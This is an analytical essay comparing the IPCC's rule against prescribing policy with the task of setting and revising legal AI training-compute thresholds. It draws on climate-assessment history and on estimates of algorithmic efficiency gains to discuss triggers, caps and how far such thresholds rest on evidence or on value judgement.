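# The IPCC's "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" rule and bodies that must set AI compute thresholds

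## The IPCC's mandate and the AI compute threshold

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that reviews research on climate change and reports what is known to governments, without telling them what to do about it. A compute threshold is an amount of computing power written into a law or treaty. Using more than that amount to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model has a legal consequence. These thresholds go out of date and need review, and the IPCC is an obvious template for a review body that many governments would have to accept. But a review of a compute threshold has to produce a number, and choosing one comes very close to telling governments what to do.

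### How the IPCC works

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988, and the UN General Assembly endorsed its creation that year. Its members are governments. The IPCC (2026) put their number at 195 in a March 2026 press release, although Donald Trump had announced in January that the United States would leave 66 international bodies, including the IPCC, as El Financiero's *‘El mayor desafío climático’* (2026) reported. Strictly speaking, the Panel consists of the governments' representatives, who make the major decisions in plenary sessions and elect a Bureau to guide the scientific work.

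Scientists write the IPCC's reports in three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers the impacts of climate change and adaptation to it, and Working Group III covers mitigation, which means limiting climate change. In August 2025, the IPCC appointed 664 experts for the current round, the seventh, from 3,771 nominated by governments and observer organisations. The IPCC does not pay them, and they do no new research for it. They read published research, judge how consistent the findings are, and use a set vocabulary to state how sure they are of each conclusion.

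The IPCC's fourth assessment, roughly 3,000 pages long, involved 450 lead authors, another 800 contributors, and more than 2,500 reviewers, who submitted over 90,000 comments (IPCC, 2010). A full assessment takes five to seven years. Few ministers will read the full report, so each one has a short Summary for Policymakers, which the participating governments approve word by word.

The rule about policy is set out in the Principles Governing IPCC Work, which governments approved in 1998 and have amended several times since. Under paragraph 2 of the version that the IPCC (2013) adopted at Batumi, reports "should be neutral with respect to policy" but may deal objectively with scientific, technical and socio-economic factors that bear on particular policies. An IPCC report may therefore discuss a carbon tax and its probable effects, for example, but may not advocate the tax.

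The better-known formula, "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", does not appear in the Principles. It is a slogan that the IPCC used in the 2010 statement and still uses to explain its role. In a factsheet, the IPCC (2024) explained that assessments may present projections under different scenarios, set out risks and discuss the implications of various responses, but do not tell policymakers which actions to take. The procedures for preparing reports use another wording, defining the Summary for Policymakers as "policy-relevant but policy-neutral" (IPCC, 2018). These phrases are not obviously equivalent, since a text can avoid prescribing a policy and still favor one. The Principles are due for review at least every five years, and a review could reconcile the wording, but at Bangkok in March 2026 the governments postponed it to later sessions.

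The IPCC's Task Force on National Greenhouse Gas Inventories comes closer to giving instructions than the rest of the panel. It writes guidelines for how countries should count their emissions, but they don't set limits on how much a country may emit.

### Training compute and why regulators count it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters to improve its performance. This takes arithmetic, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of these operations performed in training.

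The total is easy to confuse with the speed of the machine, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024) give a worked example in *Training Compute Thresholds*. One NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI data centres at the time, can perform 312 trillion operations a second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. By the same arithmetic, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips a week, or 5,000 of them about ten and a half weeks. In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely run at their rated speed.

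Regulators use compute as a proxy for the harm a model might do. Heim and Koessler's case for this proxy starts from scaling laws, the observed regularity that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, which tends to go with greater capability. More capable models can do more damage when misused, and more people come to rely on them. Each step from compute to harm holds only loosely, so some models that use a great deal of compute are harmless and some small specialised models are harmful.

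Heim and Koessler concede that other measures would track risk better. But a model has to exist before anyone can test it for dangerous abilities, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training starts, because it has to plan and pay for the chips. The figure is also easy to calculate, and an outsider such as a cloud company can check it without seeing the developer's trade secrets. A developer that dodges the threshold by using less compute normally ends up with a weaker model. Chip costs also rise with compute, so small firms and most universities stay below the threshold.

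Large training runs are detectable in principle because they need buildings full of chips drawing large amounts of power, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. But Ansari reviewed the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on figures that developers reported themselves, and that none had an independent technical way to check them. A developer can also stay under the threshold by transferring abilities from a larger model into a smaller one, or by moving some of the computation from training to the moment of use.

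A compute threshold also needs a convention for which computation to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first phase and, when they wrote, by far the largest. They would leave out later refinement, which usually took about 1% as much compute. Their approach makes sense only while the later phases stay small. A recital in the EU's AI Act (part of the explanatory text that precedes its articles) instead suggests adding up the compute used for everything done to improve the model before release.

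### Triggers, caps and rising efficiency

A compute threshold can serve one of two purposes. One is to trigger duties for the developer. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer may still train the model, but must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

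*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button", a cap that would stop anyone from training a model beyond a set amount of compute, partly through limits built into the chips. Ansari says this kind of on-chip metering still needs research and development, so for now a cap would have to rely mainly on law, inspection and control of the chip supply.

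The distinction between a trigger and a cap matters for any review body because mistakes in setting them have such different consequences. If a trigger is set too low, some firms file unnecessary reports. A cap set too low forbids models that might have been harmless and useful, and a cap set too high allows the model it was meant to stop. Heim and Koessler defend compute as an initial filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but argue that it should not generally determine which safety measures a developer must finally take. A cap uses compute as more than a filter. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that compute is an indirect proxy but think the alternative is worse, because tests for dangerous abilities cannot catch a danger that nobody thought to test for, and a pause that waits for the test comes after the model exists. How one judges a cap therefore depends largely on how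 much one fears unknown failures, which measuring FLOP cannot settle.

Whichever job it does, the number will not keep. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets per unit of compute, and it rises as researchers find better model designs and training methods. A fixed threshold therefore admits more capable models each year. Suppose the aim is to hold the permitted capability where it was on the first day. If A(t) is efficiency at time t relative to the start, the threshold has to follow

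C(t) = C(0) / A(t).

If efficiency doubled every year, for example, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 5 × 10²⁴ after one year and to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ after three.

That is the usual argument for revising the threshold downwards, and it depends on the regulator's aim. Heim and Koessler also list reasons to raise it. Experience may show that models just above the line pose little risk. Cheaper computing may bring smaller and smaller firms over the line, which would make the rules more burdensome for them and oversight more expensive for the state. Society may also get better at coping with attacks and failures, though it could equally get worse. Finally, Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. A regulator who wants to watch only the few leading developers would have to raise the threshold at about that pace, from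 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵ after a year. That is eight times the threshold in the illustration above after the same period, and the gap comes from the different aims rather than any disagreement about facts.

Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to meet regularly and revise the threshold. They suggest running a broad set of capability tests and adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than any earlier model needed. They leave open which tests to use, and they would add a substantial safety margin until testing improves. The panel would also have to decide how large that margin should be.

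### A range, a recommendation and a rule

When studies disagree, an assessment can give a range, attach a level of confidence and describe the competing views. If governments cannot reach consensus when approving a report, the IPCC's Principles provide for the text to explain their differing views and, on request, record them. A compute threshold, however, must legally be a single number on any given date. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP next March needs to know whether a duty applies, and "somewhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, medium confidence" would not settle that.

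The IPCC has recently struggled with a decision that, like a compute threshold, requires a single answer. Its member governments must decide when to publish the three reports of the seventh assessment. Some want all three in time for the 2028 "global stocktake", the formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Others, with India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal, want the reports on impacts and mitigation published afterwards. In October 2026, at Addis Ababa, the governments failed to agree for the sixth time in a row, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that meeting the 2028 date required a decision by the end of 2026. At a resumed online session in December, the governments agreed the 2027 budget but postponed the timeline decision again, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline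 talks* (2026).

This example is limited evidence, because the dispute is over a political calendar and the same governments have approved long scientific summaries word by word. Still, it illustrates how a consensus rule can delay a decision that needs a single answer. According to Skea, the deferral gives the countries that wanted later reports most of what they asked for, even though they haven't won the argument. Similarly, if reviewers couldn't agree on a new compute threshold, the old one would stay in force and, as efficiency rises, allow slightly more capable models each month.

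Much of the confusion about "an IPCC for AI" comes from conflating assessed ranges, recommended numbers and binding numbers. An assessed range describes the abilities that models trained with a given amount of compute tend to have, and how uncertain that estimate is. Nobody has to act on it. A recommended number is advice. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. The EU may ignore them, and they bear no legal responsibility for the result, but they had to choose a specific number and so implicitly say which errors they would rather make. A binding number, such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, changes what people must do, and its force depends on legal authority. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting requirement at 10²⁶ in October 2023, and a further order revoked it in January 2025, though the evidence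 about large models had not suddenly reversed.

The IPCC produces the first of these outputs. Whether it could move to the others, or another body could use its methods to do so, depends on why governments accept it. EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC authors meet for Second Lead Author Meeting of Working Group I* quotes the official view from Xiaoye Zhang, a co-chair of that group, who credited the several stages of review with making reports "policy‑relevant without being policy‑prescriptive" and said this is how the IPCC builds trust. A threshold body would have to consider the review and the refusal to prescribe separately. Governments may accept the IPCC because it doesn't prescribe. In that case, a body that must set a number starts without the main source of the IPCC's legitimacy, meaning the acceptance, by those affected, that it is entitled to its role. Or governments may accept the IPCC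 because of its review, its broad authorship and their own part in the final text. Another body could try to copy these, but it is an open question whether the procedures would still work if they had to produce a prescription.

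## What "policy-relevant", "neutral" and "prescriptive" mean

Whether a review body is prescribing depends on how the term is defined, and the IPCC's own texts define it only loosely. "Relevant", "neutral" and "prescriptive" work better as three separate tests than as points on one scale from harmless to forbidden, because a report can pass one and fail another in almost any combination.

### Three separate tests

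A report is policy-relevant if its contents could change a decision that somebody has to make. It is policy-neutral if it does not favour one policy choice over another. It is policy-prescriptive if its authors say which policy governments should adopt.

A report can be relevant without being neutral. Pearce and Mahony, in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, describe a controversy in the mid-1990s over IPCC work that put a lower value on lives in the global South than in the North. This mattered even without a policy recommendation, because putting a low value on deaths in poor countries makes the damage from warming look smaller and cutting emissions look less worthwhile.

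Authors who avoid taking sides can make a report less useful. When the IPCC was preparing its 2007 assessment, new model results suggested that the sea might rise much faster than earlier reports had projected. The method was new and the authors could not agree on the results, so they left them out of the headline statements. Pearce and Mahony ask whether that served policymakers, since people who plan coastal cities might want to know about an unlikely disaster as well as an agreed estimate.

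A report can prescribe implicitly by leaving out options, which is harder to spot than explicit prescription, where authors write that governments should do something. Suppose ministers have four ways to cut emissions from cement, and a report compares three of them neutrally and recommends none. Ministers who rely on it will never pick the fourth. Mercure, Barker and Salas argue in *The role of the IPCC in assessing actionable evidence for climate policymaking* that Working Group III's scenario process has become implicitly prescriptive despite the neutrality principle. They also complain that IPCC reports contain little analysis of how to design climate policy, so on their account the IPCC is both prescriptive and not relevant enough.

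The official rule targets explicit advice. IPCC communication material adds that the panel "may lay out policy options", which leaves open who chooses those options. Critics who want a stricter IPCC often have explicit advocacy in mind too. In *To Assess or to Advocate*, Pielke asks readers to imagine a federal statistical agency that promoted the president's policies in every unemployment report. He wants the IPCC to act as an arbiter on empirical questions, answering what policymakers ask about trends, causes and projections. This standard is clear for measuring how rainfall has changed, but it is less helpful for deciding which four ways of making cement to compare.

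### What "neutral" can sensibly mean

"Neutral" causes the most trouble of the three words. Brown and Havstad's *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy* traces the difficulty to the linear model of science advice, in which scientists establish the facts and politicians then add the values and choose. The two philosophers of science say that the IPCC has traditionally followed something like this model. They object, as Pielke does, that it could work only where the science is fairly certain and people share the same values, which is clearly not the case for climate policy. They also think it is dangerous, because values get into the advice anyway and then look like objective science. They compare this to regulatory capture, in which special interests gain influence over the bodies meant to control them.

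In a separate paper, the same two philosophers call the IPCC's claim to neutrality extremely misleading and say that misunderstandings of it have harmed the IPCC's work and image. But they do not want the IPCC to give up on neutrality, so they look for a reading of the word that is defensible as a goal and fits what the IPCC does. *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, a history of the IPCC's struggles with its slogan, cites them for the idea that the IPCC will not tell governments what to do, only that something needs to be done and that there is a range of things they might do. On this reading, the IPCC is neutral only about which response to climate change governments choose.

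This reading fits the reports much better than the idea that the IPCC has no view at all. But "something needs to be done" is already advice, though very general advice. It is compatible with a ban on prescription only because governments had said it themselves in the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, where they undertook to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. The reading also requires a range of options for the authors to be neutral among, and a body that has to publish one compute threshold ends up with a single option.

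### The mandate to recommend

The IPCC did not begin with the rule against prescribing policy. The UN General Assembly endorsed the panel in *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (resolution 43/53), which it adopted without a vote on 6 December 1988. Paragraph 10 requested "a comprehensive review and recommendations" on the state of climate science, research on social and economic impacts, possible strategies to delay, limit or mitigate climate change, existing treaties that might need strengthening, and elements of a possible climate convention. The last of these went well beyond neutral assessment, because it meant recommending the contents of a treaty.

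Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, holds up the IPCC as a model for AI researchers and quotes the request for recommendations as the IPCC's founding purpose. But the General Assembly addressed that request to the heads of the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, who were to act "through" the IPCC. In paragraph 5, which is about the IPCC itself, the Assembly endorsed a panel to provide scientific assessments of the magnitude, timing and impact of climate change "and realistic response strategies". This could mean that the panel should assess the strategies or that it should supply them.

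Târziu (2024), in *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?*, gives a third wording. He lists three original objectives, the last of which is "to formulate response strategies", and attributes them to the resolution, but that phrase does not appear there. He also says the two parent organisations set the objectives, so the wording may have come from them. He takes the third objective to mean giving policymakers clear information about the consequences of different strategies without prescribing one, but "formulate" would normally mean more than that.

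The early IPCC was closely involved in policy. Beck and Mahony (2018), in *The politics of anticipation*, describe how Working Group III reviewed existing legal instruments and worked on elements for a climate convention during the first assessment of 1988 to 1990. In their account, the IPCC was the main forum for early political negotiation and outlined the convention that governments adopted at Rio in 1992. Târziu quotes Bert Bolin, the first chairman, recalling that the panel had to invent its own procedure and that the lack of precise rules gave it "great flexibility". It did not settle on its own rules until its fifth meeting, in March 1991.

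Several developing countries disliked the arrangement because Western scientists dominated climate research, and they feared that Western countries would use the panel to dictate global climate policy. Pearce and Mahony write that India was among the states that wanted the IPCC to stop negotiating policy, and that many people there distrusted the panel as a possible tool of Western diplomatic power. In 1990, governments created a separate Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee to draft the convention, and the IPCC returned to scientific assessment. Beck and Mahony date the slogan "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive" to this moment. They add that people inside the IPCC had a different reason for the change. They believed that only a politically neutral assessment could preserve the panel's scientific credibility.

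Governments later wrote the narrower job into the Principles Governing IPCC Work. Paragraph 2 defines the IPCC's role as "to assess" and does not include recommendations among its tasks. The ban on prescribing therefore began partly as a settlement about who would write climate policy. Governments and authors have argued ever since over where facts stop and values start, partly because the ban did not rest on a worked-out theory of that boundary.

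### The burning embers

According to *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, policing the line between policy-relevant and policy-prescriptive is arguably a defining feature of all the IPCC's controversies. One of the longest-running is over a chart nicknamed "burning embers". The 1992 convention committed governments to preventing dangerous interference with the climate but did not specify how much warming was dangerous. To help governments decide, authors in Working Group II drew a chart for the third assessment, published in 2001, with their estimates of the temperatures at which different kinds of harm would set in. Its colours blurred into one another to convey uncertainty, which gave the chart its nickname. The authors meant to estimate the harms and leave policymakers to judge what was dangerous.

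The reviewers did not accept that the chart kept them apart. One reviewer for the US government thought that merely implying there was enough evidence to judge what was "dangerous" came too close to prescribing policy. Others thought the chart put the onset of danger much too late. Reviewing the next assessment, a US reviewer found the chapter far too normative, almost "theological", while a German reviewer wanted it to engage much more closely with 2 °C, which was then emerging as a political target. A draft of the fifth assessment's chart related the colours to 1.5 °C and 2 °C. When governments met to approve the summary, the United Kingdom, with Slovenia's support, proposed removing the dotted lines to "appear scientifically neutral".

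By the definitions above, the chart is not prescriptive, because it names no policy and does not show readers what to do. But even this description required a value judgement about where one colour gives way to the next, since temperature measurements cannot settle how much loss counts as a high risk. The chart's defenders reply that its authors were open about this judgement, and some reviewers praised them for that.

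The American and the German also started from different assumptions about whether governments had already chosen a limit. If governments have not chosen one, a line at 2 °C looks like a hint that they should choose 2 °C. If they have, or nearly have, the same line shows them where their limit falls among the harms.

### Pathways that rely on carbon removal

Harder disputes followed when the IPCC turned from assessing the harm to assessing ways of avoiding it. In 2006, it decided to commission scenarios of future emissions from outside modelling teams instead of writing its own, so that it would continue to assess knowledge and not produce it. The new scenarios would start from an end point in 2100, expressed as radiative forcing (the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre). Experts met in September 2007 to choose a representative set.

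Beck and Mahony recount a disagreement over whether the lowest pathway should end at 2.9 watts or a stricter 2.6. Only one modelling group had ever produced a 2.6 pathway, so it was not very representative of the literature. The climate researchers Malte Meinshausen and Bill Hare, among others, replied that leaving it out would itself be "policy prescriptive", because scientists would then not assess that future and governments would not consider the policies that led to it. The IPCC had promised to cover the full range of the literature, and it kept 2.6 under consideration, subject to a technical check.

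A special committee checked whether the pathway's assumptions, logic and calculations were sound, and all four modelling groups that tried to reproduce it succeeded. They all relied on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), which means growing crops that absorb carbon dioxide, burning them for energy, and capturing and burying the carbon. Nobody had tested BECCS at anything near the scale the models assumed, and the committee warned that the assumptions about technology and institutions would be "very challenging to achieve". The committee still recommended the pathway because it was coherent and reproducible.

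By avoiding one prescription, the IPCC may have introduced another. Beck and Mahony argue that scenarios have a "world-making" power. Once an authoritative body publishes a future that depends on BECCS, governments and firms begin to treat the technology as available and plan around it. BECCS did appear increasingly in national scenarios after 2015. Pearce and Mahony complain more simply that the IPCC and its science advisers played down how much the scenarios depended on a technology that barely existed, and avoided the question of whether societies would give huge areas of land to energy crops.

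The world-making claim is difficult to prove. Governments that have failed to cut emissions have their own reasons to like the promise of removing carbon later, and might have planned for it without the IPCC. Also, if every influential description counts as a prescription, the word no longer distinguishes the IPCC from a campaign group. The 2007 episode supports a narrower claim that still undermines the IPCC's neutrality. Including the 2.6 pathway encouraged one kind of policy, omitting it would have discouraged another, and neither choice would have left policy unaffected. The IPCC could still control whether the assumption about BECCS was obvious to readers.

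### The 1.5 °C statement

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments committed to holding warming well below 2 °C and to "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5 °C. As part of the deal, they asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5 °C. The report, published in 2018, is best known for finding that in modelled pathways with little or no overshoot of 1.5 °C, global carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

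Grammatically, this statement describes the results of some computer models. But a minister whose government had signed the Paris Agreement could reasonably read it as an instruction, because the government had already adopted the goal. This makes it a conditional recommendation of the form "if you want this goal, you need this measure". The IPCC did not tell anyone to aim for 1.5 °C. If the same result had been published before any government had mentioned 1.5 °C, it would have been only a finding about a strict scenario.

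Governments had named a temperature but had not decided how much temporary overshoot they would accept or how sure they wanted to be of success. Somebody had to choose both before the models could produce a figure. Across the pathways, the central range for the 2030 emissions cut was 40% to 60%, though people remember "about 45%".

Critics also worried about the choice of means. In *Part V* (2022), edited by De Pryck and Hulme, the sociologists Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist examine the report's four illustrative pathways. All four rely on new technology and assume that economies can keep growing while carbon emissions are decoupled from energy demand. None involves radical social or economic change, although the report stresses the need for it in general terms. Because many of the report's pathways include large investments in nuclear power and carbon removal, Lidskog and Sundqvist say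 that readers will take the IPCC to be advocating those technologies. They conclude that the IPCC has already moved towards prescription and now needs to offer policy advice.

Their evidence supports the complaint about missing options better than it supports the conclusion. A conditional recommendation can stay within the rule against prescribing if its authors consider enough ways of meeting the goal. Options were missing partly because few researchers had studied how to reach 1.5 °C when the request arrived, and a body that may only assess existing research cannot fill the gaps in it.

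### Map-makers and corridors

In 2015, Ottmar Edenhofer, a former co-chair of Working Group III, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch proposed a general model of this kind of work, in which the assessor is a map-maker. Policymakers name possible destinations, and experts chart several routes to each, with their costs, side effects and risks. The policymakers then choose, and they may change their destination after seeing the routes, because a goal that looked attractive may turn out to require measures nobody wants. Edenhofer and Kowarsch accept that value judgments enter at every stage of this work. They propose presenting different value positions side by side, so that experts do not have to pretend to have none.

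This is the "pragmatic-enlightened model". *Climate science advice and values* (2024), a thesis that tests the model against the IPCC, describes its main attraction. Philosophers have argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements, because they must decide how much evidence is enough when being wrong has consequences (the argument from inductive risk). The model allows for these judgements but leaves the final choice among alternatives to policymakers, to try to limit the damage.

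One objection is that whoever maps the policy options also decides which ones are considered. Silke Beck, one of the two researchers behind the world-making argument, and Jeroen Oomen wrote in 2021 that the IPCC, in acting as a map-maker, has also been a corridor-maker. The models behind its pathways are used to find low-cost ways forward within a growing world economy. Pathways that involve slower growth or a deep change in how people live either fail the models' tests or are never included in the models. Policymakers are still free to choose, but the options they are given are similar.

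Edenhofer and Kowarsch could reply that this is a complaint about a bad map, which can be fixed by adding routes, including some that start from unfashionable assumptions. That seems partly right, and some modellers have begun to build scenarios that don't assume continued growth. But no map shows every route, so experts still have to choose which to leave out. They can justify that choice in public, but they can't hand it to policymakers, who would first need to see the missing routes. Some people want to abandon the distinction between relevant and prescriptive, including a group of IPCC authors who called in 2023 for a right to prescribe. A body that wants to keep the distinction needs a finer measure than whether its advice is prescriptive.

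### A scale from description to decision

The cases suggest five steps. The examples about compute below are invented, and T stands for some test of a dangerous ability.

| Step | Climate | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Emissions from human activity have warmed the planet. | Most models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pass test T. |
| Comparison of options | A carbon tax would cut emissions by this much at this cost, and a fuel standard by that much at that cost. | A trigger at 10²⁵ would catch nearly all such models and burden many firms; one at 10²⁶ would miss some and burden few. |
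| Conditional recommendation | To hold warming to 1.5 °C with little overshoot, cut carbon dioxide by about 45% by 2030. | To have nearly every model that passes T reported, set the trigger no higher than 10²⁵. |
| Unconditional recommendation | Governments should hold warming to 1.5 °C. | The trigger should be 10²⁵. |
| Decision | This country may emit no more than this amount. | From 1 January, the trigger is 10²⁵. |

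The IPCC works on the first two steps and, since the Paris Agreement, on the third. The burning embers diagram belongs to the first step, although it includes a value judgement. A statement can move to a higher step without any change in its wording when governments adopt the goal it refers to, as happened with pathways to 1.5 °C.

The scale measures only what a report says, so it does not detect omissions. A report on the second step can still steer readers toward a narrow range of options by leaving others out, and anyone applying the scale has to check for this separately. The last step differs in kind from the others because it concerns legal force. If a legislature writes a goal and a formula into law and an expert body only does the calculation, that body issues a binding number while making fewer value judgements than an adviser who recommends 10²⁵ because it seems about right.

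Whether a proposed compute threshold is a conditional or an unconditional recommendation depends on whether someone else has chosen the goal. Of the two revisions worked out earlier for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, one lowers it to hold permitted capability steady, and the other raises it to keep watch on only the leading developers. Each is a conditional recommendation if the government has chosen that aim, and experts could defend both in the same report without contradicting themselves. If no government has chosen between the aims, a panel that publishes only one of the numbers makes that choice itself, and its recommendation is unconditional even if its report consists entirely of graphs.

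A vague goal does not help much. "Systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act works much like "dangerous interference" in the 1992 climate convention. Both terms show that governments want to avoid something bad, but not how much of it they will tolerate. Climate negotiators did not put a temperature goal into a treaty until Paris, and the fight over the burning embers diagram happened before then. An expert who proposes a threshold for "systemic risk" today has to decide which abilities make a model dangerous and what chance of missing a dangerous model is acceptable. Unless lawmakers have settled both questions, the proposal is on the fourth step, even if the expert calls it technical advice.

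A panel in this position could replace its single threshold with a table of three or four, each based on a different tolerated chance of missing a dangerous model and listed with the burden it would put on developers. Ministers would then choose one. This keeps the panel on the third step as long as ministers make the choice themselves. If they simply adopt whichever threshold the panel put in the middle, the panel has in effect set it.

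## How much of a compute threshold is evidence and how much is judgement

Every compute threshold depends partly on evidence about how capable a model trained with a given amount of compute will be, how fast that changes, how well compute predicts danger, and how much capability a developer can add after training. It also depends on judgements about which harms count, how much risk is acceptable and who should bear the consequences if the limit is wrong. The evidence is better than critics of compute thresholds sometimes suggest, but regulators cannot get a number from it without making those judgements.

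### What a given amount of compute buys

Capability tends to rise by a similar step each time a developer multiplies training compute by the same factor. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) on a single scale and wrote the relationship as

C = k log F + b.

Here C is the model's capability score, F is its training compute, k is how much extra compute raises C, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. A fixed threshold does not account for gains in algorithmic efficiency, which raise b.

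How closely compute tracks capability depends on which models are compared. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times more compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 69%. Compute accounted for 80–90% of performance among the best models of their time, but for only 32% of the variation across all 809.

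This favours a trigger over a cap. A trigger that aims to catch a few leading developers works where compute predicts capability best, whereas a cap has to keep every model trained below it, including unusually efficient ones, from reaching the capability it is meant to prevent. Mertens and colleagues found that such efficient models are common. Among models from the same developer, and after allowing for release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as well as those at the 10th percentile would have with 41 times more compute. On a mathematics test the gap was 186-fold. Part of these gaps may come from refinement after pre-training, which the study's compute estimates would miss because they were based on the size of the model and its initial training data.

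### How fast the threshold would have to fall

If efficiency multiplies by the same factor g every year, the rule for holding the permitted capability constant becomes

T(t) = T₀ / gᵗ,

where T₀ is the starting threshold and t is the number of years since. The table starts from 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

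| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Threshold after one year | Threshold after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10²² | 3.9 × 10²¹ |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |

Researchers have published all four of these rates. After two years, annual rates of 3 and 16 produce thresholds that differ by a factor of 28.

The figure of 3 comes from an older study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues estimated 6 for more recent models. They first estimated k, the benefit of extra compute, from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. They then used k to calculate b for each leading model and measured how much b rose per year. The rise was equivalent to needing about a sixth as much compute each year for the same capability. The estimates ranged from 1 to 50, mostly because the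 three families gave different values of k. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, they got about 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

The higher rates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how much less compute a later model needs to match an earlier model's score. For each score on an index of ten tests, the author tracked the least compute any model had used to reach it and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median across scores was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average with subjective weights was about 60-fold. Overall, the author expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

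These studies measure different things, so 16 does not contradict 6. Ho and colleagues tried to isolate better methods at the frontier, and they excluded distilled models, meaning smaller models that learn from a larger one's output. MIRI measured how fast followers catch up, and followers can copy proven methods, distil, and benefit from refinement after pre-training. The catch-up rate matters more to a regulator who wants to keep everyone below a known danger level. But if a worldwide cap stopped new frontier models, catch-up would probably slow once followers had learned what they could from the existing ones.

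The catch-up estimate is also very noisy. In the detailed results of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the yearly gain is about 2× at one score and about 30,000× at another. A critic in the comments argued that this spread shows the method is unreliable, and that later models may be better tuned to the tests. When the author reran the analysis without two models the critic distrusted, the weighted average fell from about 60× to 44×, while the median stayed at 16×. The critic eventually accepted that 3× was too low for catch-up and forecast a fall of about 13-fold over a year for one capability level, which the author also thought quite likely. Their similar forecasts are better evidence than the headline numbers, because the two disagreed about the method.

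Other estimates span a similar range. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects published annual factors from 1.1 to 300. The author's best guess is 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though he suggests that guess could easily change. Using that interval, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to between 4 × 10²⁰ and 2.5 × 10²³ after two years.

A regulator should not put the widely quoted fall in AI prices into the formula. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites falls of 9 to 900 times a year in the price of using a model of fixed capability, but these reflect better chips, pricing decisions and extra training that makes a model cheaper to run, as well as better algorithms. After adjustment for hardware, the fall due to algorithms is about 3.2 times a year on one test, for models that anyone can download.

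The formula also assumes that g is the same at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls such progress "scale-free", meaning that doubling efficiency has the same effect on capability as doubling compute. There is some evidence against this assumption. In experiments described by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times more efficient than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. These runs were tiny, and applying the trend to modern scales means extrapolating across about a 100,000-fold increase in compute. If the pattern holds, though, gains are smaller at lower compute, and a shrinking cap could shrink more slowly than the table suggests.

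A cap might also slow progress directly. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a review by researchers in Chicago, which found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. But better training data may explain much of the recent progress, and a cap would slow improvements in data less. Nobody has observed g under a worldwide cap, so a panel would have to revise its estimate of g once the cap was in force.

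### From compute to danger

Compute predicts test scores better than it predicts harm. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), compute is a limited predictor of risk because it doesn't reflect how developers distribute a model or how widely people use it. Training a model takes the same number of FLOP whether the company keeps it behind its own controls or gives it away. Models for different kinds of data also need vastly different amounts of compute, so a threshold that suits language models may not suit others.

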